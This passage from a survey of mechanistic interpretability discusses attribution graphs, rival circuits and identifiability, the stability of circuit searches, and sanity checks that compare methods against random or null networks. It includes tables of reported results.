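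In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) also keep errors as nodes, but they test how much their circuits depend on those errors. They attached autoencoders to the attention layers, MLP blocks and residual stream of two models, and looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B to explain half.

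However, an error node can carry everything that the autoencoder missed at that location, so it is not comparable to a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell severely, while removing those of the attention layers and MLP blocks did less damage. They also scored only the last two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words, and these differed between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

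The hand-labelled circuits were smaller still, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21. The labels are easy to follow. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry this information past a clause such as "that the managers like". But these circuits recover only about a fifth of the performance, so they cannot show that the models mainly do the task this way. The evidence that the features are necessary is better, since ablating only a few of them eliminated performance even with every error node left in place.

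### Fixed attention patterns

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". The graph does not show why the model attended to that word, so a reader might conclude that the earlier "Aunt" played no part. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

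Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the method to attention. A head scores each pair of positions before converting the scores into attention weights. If $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the feature activations at the attending position and the position it attends to, the score is

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, (v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K v_j) + \text{terms involving biases and errors}.$$

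Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" were responding partly to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already moved information about "Aunt" to the word "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the name features in the input to the copying heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. To get this result, they had to suppress the features in the input to 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, so they suspect that later heads had been compensating.

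Kamath and colleagues also studied a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question. Instead, they found one set of heads that attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another that does so when it doesn't. In both cases, features on "banana" contributed to the answer, and the features alone gave no clear reason why the answers differed. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input that directs these heads' attention was enough to flip the answer to "No". A graph with fixed attention would have included the edges from "banana" but would not have shown the comparison.

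The extension replaces transcoders with autoencoders on the residual stream, so the steps through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and their edges may hold only for the prompt being studied. It explains a head's attention scores but does not directly explain its attention pattern, because positions compete for attention. Errors can also still hide part of the computation. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes obscured how the model had determined which answer was correct.

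Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They propose splitting the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few interpretable parts.

### Features that stay inactive

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the form of a question and −4 from a feature that responds to a famous name. Its total input is −1, so it stays inactive, and the graph omits both the feature and the edge that suppressed it. Without the famous name, it would have been active at 3 and the model might have declined to answer.

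Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and examining features active in either set. Someone who studied a single hallucinated answer could identify the features that promoted it and miss the actual fault, the suppression of the "can't answer" features. Comparing prompts helps, but the researcher needs some idea of what to compare.

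### Small effects and simplified diagrams

For another prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show how pruning affects completeness.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the circuit from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17, an average of less than 0.001 per node. Each of the 181 removed nodes looks negligible, but together they account for more of the completeness than the 28 nodes removed in the final step. Treating the remaining 55 as the whole mechanism would therefore be a mistake.

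Published diagrams usually leave out much more. Ameisen and colleagues omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a maths problem. They deliberately do not measure whether the parts shown are sufficient. They also merge similar features by hand into single boxes, because the features are often narrower than the concept of interest. Across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. A box labelled "say 'during'" may contain different features on the next prompt.

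### Does the replacement work like the original?

On varied text, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The interpretability company Goodfire reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. In vision transformers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at all positions.

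Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and concludes that poor features can't be why it didn't find a certain kind of circuit in that model. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can give the right output and still lack the features for one of the model's steps.

Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to skipping steps. Suppose the model's first layer turns signal $a$ into $b$, and its second turns $b$ into $c$. A single cross-layer feature could read $a$ and write both $b$ and $c$. The graph would then show no edge from $b$ to $c$, wrongly implying that removing $b$ would leave $c$ intact. Training can favour this shortcut because the sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. At low activations, two features that each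 write a vector of length 1 add about 2 units to the penalty, while one feature that writes both vectors adds about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. If the model itself works this way, the shorter graph leaves out that interaction.

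They also compared their graphs with the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, and compared how later activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, and larger transcoders did not reduce it. The graphs therefore support claims about neighbouring steps better than claims about long chains.

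Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question how many of the features correspond to anything in the model. In 13 single-layer transcoders, they found that features closely matching one MLP neuron typically accounted for over half of the feature activity in late layers. The other features varied more with the random seed. By their counts, 94% of the neuron-like features in a transcoder with about 32,000 features reappeared under another seed, compared with about 9% of the rest.

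They also replaced MLP blocks with only their most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. This replacement reconstructed the activations less accurately than transcoders did, but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour. (Other researchers have found interpretable-looking autoencoder features in transformers with random weights.) However, transcoders were much better at isolating specific two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the intended phrase in about 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

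Goodfire compared an attribution graph with GPT-2's known circuit for completing a range of years. The neurons in that circuit promote years later than whatever starting year the prompt gives. Goodfire built its graph from one prompt, with the starting year 1711, and found relevant features that behaved differently. One favoured large numbers, particularly those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year. Another contributed only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. These features may describe the computation for 1711 reasonably well, but a general account of the task would need many more features.

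### A graph as a hypothesis

Ameisen and colleagues use a graph to suggest mechanisms, which they then test by changing features in the original model, rather than treating the graph as a finished explanation. A joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, hosted on Neuronpedia, compares the work to biology. Biologists can establish that one gene regulates another without describing the whole cell, and a graph with many gaps can likewise lead to a correct finding.

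Marks and colleagues show that such findings can be useful even without a complete circuit. They trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. In the Pythia version of the experiment, they judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant to the profession and ablated them. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while ablating random features made almost no difference.

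This is a good answer to the objection that an incomplete graph is worthless, but the interventions are often weaker tests than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in both the graph and the interventions, so the interventions cannot reveal errors caused by fixing them. They also point out that fixed attention nearly guarantees the predicted effect along a direct edge, since the graph and the intervention use the same weights. Only the effects further along the path test the hypothesis. They usually report the layer where intervening has the largest effect, and they often have to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changes too little. Such large changes may activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

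A control can rule out some of these explanations. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each intervention with an intervention on the same number of random features, from the same layers but unrelated to the concept. If both change the answer equally often, the label on the chosen features doesn't explain the effect. Repeating a successful intervention without freezing the attention patterns would also show whether the effect persists when the model runs normally.

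Neither check helps test a claim that the model lacks some step, because researchers choose what to test from the features in the graph. A step missing from the graph could still be in an error node or an attention pattern that the graph doesn't explain.

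## Can several different circuits explain the same behaviour?

More than one circuit in a network can pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence leaves only one possible value for it. If we know only that $x + y = 10$, then $x$ is not identifiable, because 3 fits as well as 6. Measuring the total more precisely won't help, but if we also learn that $x - y = 2$, then $x$ must be 6. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation would pass the same tests.

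There is no general reason to expect only one circuit to explain a behaviour. A network has an enormous number of possible circuits, and many of them may be equally faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *underspecification*, the data are too weak to choose between several descriptions, and it helps to restrict which descriptions are allowed. In *overdetermination*, the network really has several routes that can each produce the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

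### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained them on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, so there are $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, ways to keep or remove them.

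In one network of this size, 85 circuits computed XOR without error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, each assigning a logical operation to every neuron in the circuit. For example, suppose one neuron is active when either input is 1, another is active when both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. We can call the second neuron an AND gate that blocks the output when the neuron is active, or a NAND gate that permits the output when the neuron is inactive. These two interpretations differ only in notation, so if the count includes such pairs, it overstates how much the interpretations disagree.

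Méloux, Maniu and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. An algorithm aligns perfectly with a network if changing one of its intermediate values always has the same effect on the answer as patching the matching neurons. They tested two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments across the two, so even a perfect alignment did not show which algorithm the network used. They also varied the layers from two to five neurons and examined a network trained on images of handwritten digits, and again found that explanations were not unique.

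XOR is a weak test, however, because it has only four possible inputs. A circuit that gave random answers would get all four right one time in sixteen, so some of the 85 circuits might fail a harder test.

### Trying to narrow down the candidates

Researchers posting on the forum LessWrong in 2026 ran harder tests on small XOR networks. They listed the possible subcircuits and kept those that were right on all four inputs. They then compared the leading candidates by observing outputs on unusual inputs, intervening on individual nodes, and testing counterfactuals by patching activations between clean and corrupted runs.

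| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Observe outputs on noisy or very large inputs | The two leading candidates stay tied |
| Change nodes inside the circuit, within their normal range | One candidate follows the full network slightly better |
| Change those nodes to extreme values | Most candidates pass |
| Change nodes outside the circuit, within their normal range | Both leading candidates pass |
| Change those nodes to extreme values | Every candidate fails |
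| Patch the circuit between clean and corrupted runs | Several candidates score perfectly |
| Patch everything outside the circuit | One candidate is clearly best |

The most informative test examined the part of the network that the circuit left out. Tests with extreme values were less useful, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at high inputs, which makes different circuits behave alike. The results of the observational tests also depended on how the network had been trained. In a second network, trained without noise, one candidate performed better on noisy inputs and another on very large ones, so observation alone did not identify a best candidate overall.

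The final winner was a set of neurons, and several versions of it with different connections between those neurons scored the same on every counterfactual test. We also can't work out which subcircuit is correct from the fact that the network computes XOR, so the winner is the best candidate by these scores but hasn't been confirmed.

### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 by finding one circuit, then repeating the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the IOI task this gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either one. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random circuits of those sizes would share only about 46 edges.

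They then ran the search 20 times and found 11 edges common to all 20 circuits. They take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share no edges. The 11 edges also performed the task more than 90% of the time on their own, and three of them reached 86.7%.

Those three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the names they attend to. Because the search zero-ablated every other edge, nothing from the prompt reaches the head's queries or keys, so it must attend equally to every token. If a name appears twice, the head will therefore suppress it about twice as much as a name that appears once. The circuit can probably find the right answer just by counting how often each name appears, but Wang and colleagues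 found that GPT-2 uses a different method.

The core is not strictly necessary either. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could still find one for each order of the names by searching separately.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, a large model must contain different circuits that behave almost identically. If each edge adds a small amount to the answer, there are so many possible sets of edges that some will have nearly the same total. This shows that rival circuits exist, but not that the model uses them. Chen and colleagues believe that their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads. A circuit's success with everything else set to zero is weak evidence that it is active in normal operation.

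Stricter tests do leave fewer competing circuits. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when the circuits only had to perform the task, and 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made exhaustive testing practical in larger models by limiting it to 12 neurons selected for each question. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

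Across three models with between one and two billion parameters, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference for the right answer was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. A simple explanation is that the neurons' effects roughly add up. If the full group shifts the logit difference by 10 and each half shifts it by 5, either half alone can overturn a lead of 3 but not a lead of 6. Calling such a group "the Simba neurons" would wrongly suggest that the neurons work as a single unit.

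### How much circuits change between searches

Most researchers run a circuit search once and report the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the result changes when the search is repeated. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement and completing a range of years. Their search methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients, average it over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges.

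They used a *bootstrap* to imitate collecting slightly different data. They built each new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the whole search on 100 of these datasets. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrases of the original prompts.

| Change to the data | Average edge overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
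|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, probably partly because a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, which gives the search fewer distinct examples. The rows are also not fully comparable, because the last one leaves out subject–verb agreement, which was not paraphrased.

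Changing the search settings could matter more. On the task of completing a range of years, two versions of the method found circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model that each disagreed with the model about 20% of the time, but their overlaps with a typical circuit were 0.571 and 0.086. Some overlaps on IOI were as low, but those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlaps are better evidence that the search failed than that IOI has several good explanations.

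Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning the search on bootstrap datasets and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits, along with how much the circuits' error varies relative to its mean. They also advise researchers to justify their settings, try others, and vary the corrupted inputs. A circuit that appears only under particular settings should come with a warning that it depends on them.

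Some of this variation comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. The usual method changes the corrupted input into the clean one in small steps and averages the gradient over them, as if an edge's activation changed equally at each step. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. Suppose there are two steps, with gradients of 4 and 0, and the activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the first. The usual score is 2, but the weighted score is 4, which is the real effect. Circuits found on different samples of the data overlapped at least as much with weighted scores as with the usual ones, and often more.

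Other variation between circuits reflects real differences in how the model works. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that matched the prompts' templates and shared almost no edges. If the model handles differently worded prompts in different ways, an average over all of them may describe none of them well. A better search cannot fix this, because a single circuit for the whole task may not exist.

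*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 small by trying 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. About 48% of these circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. The median pair shared only 4% of their edges, partly because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit cannot overlap with a 1,000-edge one by more than 1%. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in where they placed the behaviour, compared with 38% for random circuits.

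Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, unlike the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found to work across word frequencies. Mahale's circuits therefore cannot all explain the same behaviour well, so much of the difference between them must come from errors in the search.

### Paradoxes in the IOI criteria

In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván showed that Wang and colleagues' formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality do not guarantee singling out the right circuit, even when all three are applied together and exactly.

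Their example is a model in which node A does the whole task. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing only one of these two makes the answer wrong, so the score $F$ is 1 when A is present with both or neither of them, and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | $F$ | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A, +1, −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

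The circuit in the second row is incomplete, but either adding −1 or removing +1 fixes it. The sets of nodes that the completeness test removes include the empty set, and removing nothing leaves just the faithfulness test. An unfaithful circuit therefore always counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra node rather than a missing one.

The circuits in the first and third rows pass all three tests, although one contains the other. The minimality test does not reject the larger circuit because it removes nodes one at a time, and removing either +1 or −1 alone lowers the score to 0. Niels and Iván suggest also testing groups of nodes, which would show that the pair can be removed without changing the score. The result also depends on how the researcher divides the model into nodes. If we treat +1 and −1 as a single node, removing it changes nothing, so the larger circuit is no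 longer minimal.

Completeness also requires a circuit to include every backup component, even one that does nothing on ordinary inputs. Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against this. The requirement makes sense if the goal is to predict what happens when parts of the model are damaged, but less so if the goal is to describe how the model normally works.

Picking the highest faithfulness score is not a reliable way to choose between candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructs pairs of equally large circuits in which the higher-scoring one is worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on new examples. Some circuits score higher simply because ablating everything around them disrupts them less.

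### Does an explanation have to be unique?

On one view, an explanation should name the mechanism that produces the behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's explanations as causal, falsifiable and "ontic" (about things that really exist inside the model). If two such explanations conflict, at least one is wrong, and a test that both pass cannot identify which.

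Lin and Liu (2026) put this as "Validation is not identification" in *Position*. They examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to infer a cause from its results. They want researchers to state those assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

The other view is that an explanation only needs to support prediction and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model built to answer chosen questions about the network, and judges it by how well it answers them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares this with constructive empiricism, the position in philosophy of science that one can accept a theory because it predicts observations correctly, without believing its claims about things nobody can observe. Practical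 aims can also lead to this view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to work whose progress it can measure on test tasks.

The two views are closer than they sound, because different explanations need not conflict. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can describe a neuron firing or the ion channels that make it fire, and both descriptions are correct. Someone who wants to name the mechanism can accept this, and also that a network has two routes to an answer, but they cannot accept two incompatible accounts of the same route, such as two algorithms with different intermediate steps.

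Explanations that agree on every tested input can make different predictions about new ones, as Drori's pronoun circuits did when both names had the same gender. So even a researcher who cares only about prediction, and doesn't need a unique explanation, must still rule out rivals that would fail where the explanation will be used. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* accepts that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but argues that the lack of one is a problem for anyone who wants understanding.

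When researchers have analysed only part of a network to find a circuit, the two views require different evidence. Suppose again that a model has two routes to an answer, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and a researcher has found only $C_1$. To call it the mechanism, the researcher must show that the intact model uses $C_1$ and that no other route contributes. To use it for prediction, the researcher only needs to show that $C_1$ gives the model's answers on the relevant inputs. Control can require more than prediction. Strengthening $C_1$ may make the model give the answer more often, but stopping the model from giving it requires finding $C_2$ as well.

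## Does a method give the right result where the answer is known?

Nobody knows for certain which circuit a trained language model uses for a given behaviour, so to check whether a new method gives the right answer, researchers need networks where that answer is known. Some of these networks lack the mechanism in question, and the method should report nothing, as in Drori's nonsense pronoun task. Others contain a mechanism that researchers planted for the method to find. A method needs both kinds of test, because a method that never reported anything would pass the first kind, and a method that reported every node would find every planted mechanism.

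### Randomising weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier. The simplest computes the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation does the same calculation but discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

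They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises one ought to change. The gradient maps did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

Methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value gave a mixed result in the experiments. The bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs soon stopped matching the original map. The outline can stay visible because a pixel with a value of zero gives a product of zero whatever its gradient is. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 4. Random gradients of 2, −1, 1 and −2 give products of 0, 0, 5 and −8, while random gradients of −1,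 3, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −10 and 4. The signs and sizes differ, but both maps highlight the same two pixels.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could not have learned what distinguishes the classes, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. If doctors' diagnoses were randomly reassigned to CT scans and an explanation stayed the same, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

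Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no model or training. Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one layer of small filters to show why this can happen. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active, and that pattern changes at an edge, even if the filters are random. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may assume that the network used the outline.

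A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for finding faults in a trained model or explaining what it learned. Passing shows only that the method's output depends on the weights or labels, and even a method that scrambled the weights into noise would pass the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion needs further evidence, such as how the classifier's output changes when those regions are removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, still lists failed sanity checks among the methods' common problems.

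### Autoencoders on random transformers

One measure of a sparse autoencoder's quality is whether its features are easy to describe. To test a feature, a language model reads passages that activate it, writes a description, and then uses the description to judge which marked words in other passages also activate it. Even if the descriptions predict activation well for most features, this doesn't by itself show that the autoencoder has found concepts that the network learned.

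Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this inference on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on several versions with random weights. For the largest model, descriptions of features were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained one. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower relative to the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding that the same kind of score distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

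A further control shows that the high scores come from each word always entering the network as the same vector. When Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the descriptions became almost useless. In the random networks, each word's vector stayed the same, so an autoencoder could find features that respond to particular words. One feature in an untrained model responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are very easy to describe, but a network can have them without learning anything.

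There is a mathematical reason for a random layer to preserve this structure. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few features from a large set, written $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the activations sparser in small experiments.

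Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many words yet were easy to describe. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. The average description score doesn't reflect this difference, so a high score is poor evidence of learned computation. Low spread in a late layer, however, is a reason for suspicion.

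### Random features in a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction stayed fixed at its random starting value, and training could adjust only which inputs activated the feature. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has found the model's own features, both versions should score much worse than an ordinarily trained autoencoder. The table compares the second version with ordinary training, mostly on Gemma 2 2B.

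| Test | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are close, but a direction near its random start is not a random direction. A feature that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6) without breaking the rule, which raises its cosine similarity with (0, 1) from 0 to 0.6. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, this leaves plenty of room to learn.

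Completely fixed directions are a stricter comparison, and the gap is wider. They reproduced only 0.58 of the variation, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. But they matched ordinary autoencoders on recognising a concept, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will always have a few that happen to line up with a concept. The score for recognising concepts is therefore the weakest evidence that the features are real, while changing facts does depend partly on learning the directions.

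They present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of autoencoders themselves. An autoencoder that clearly beat these baselines would have better evidence behind it, but that evidence would be about its features in general. Any particular feature could still be an accident.

### Aligning an algorithm with a random network

Tests that intervene on a network can seem safer than descriptions because they check what the network does. *Causal abstraction* is the general theory behind matching an algorithm's intermediate values to parts of a network, as Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did in small networks. Researchers score a match by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often swapping one of these values between two runs has the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search looks for matching directions,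 so its map between network and algorithm is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if there is no limit on the alignment map. Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation.

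A small example shows how a map can do the work that it attributes to the network. Suppose a layer simply holds two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and later layers compute their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The reversible map

$$(a, b) \mapsto (a \text{ XOR } b,\ b)$$

has the answer as its first coordinate, although the network has not computed it yet. Take a run on (1, 0), whose answer is 1, and another on (1, 1), whose answer is 0. We replace the first coordinate of the first run with 0, which gives (0, 0), and mapping back gives $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. The later layers then output 0, exactly as they would if this layer had already stored the answer. The test puts the XOR in the wrong layer and still scores 100%.

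With more powerful maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% on the indirect object identification task in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Structure in the inputs can't justify these results, because the claim is that the network carries out an algorithm for a task that it doesn't do.

Limiting the map to linear functions blocks the proof and would also block the XOR example. But this assumes that models store concepts linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. However, they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, which suggests a practical compromise. A researcher could fit maps of the same complexity to a trained and a random network,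 and treat only the difference in score as evidence.

### A hypothesis test against null networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions. They had tested many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 200 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will appear significant by chance.

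The paper reproduces the mistake in a version of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in the model's layers correlate significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicts the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations but not the probe's success, which is a real effect.

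To deal with such effects, a researcher runs the whole method on many *null networks*, which lack the mechanism but otherwise resemble the trained one. Let $T_\text{obs}$ be the method's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on null network $b$, out of $B$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_\text{obs}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If three of 100 null networks score at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With twenty null networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, which is just below 0.05. At a 5% threshold, about one test in twenty can still give a false positive, even though the paper states that no dead-salmon results can remain if the null networks have entirely random weights. A researcher who tests many layers therefore also needs to correct for the number of tests.

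The paper applies the test to three uses of probes, with 100 null networks in each.

| Probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with null networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review, from BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is reliably better |
| Part of speech of a word, from BERT | Better | Only middle layers are reliably better |
| Location of a named place, from Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first layer | Reliably better in the final layers |

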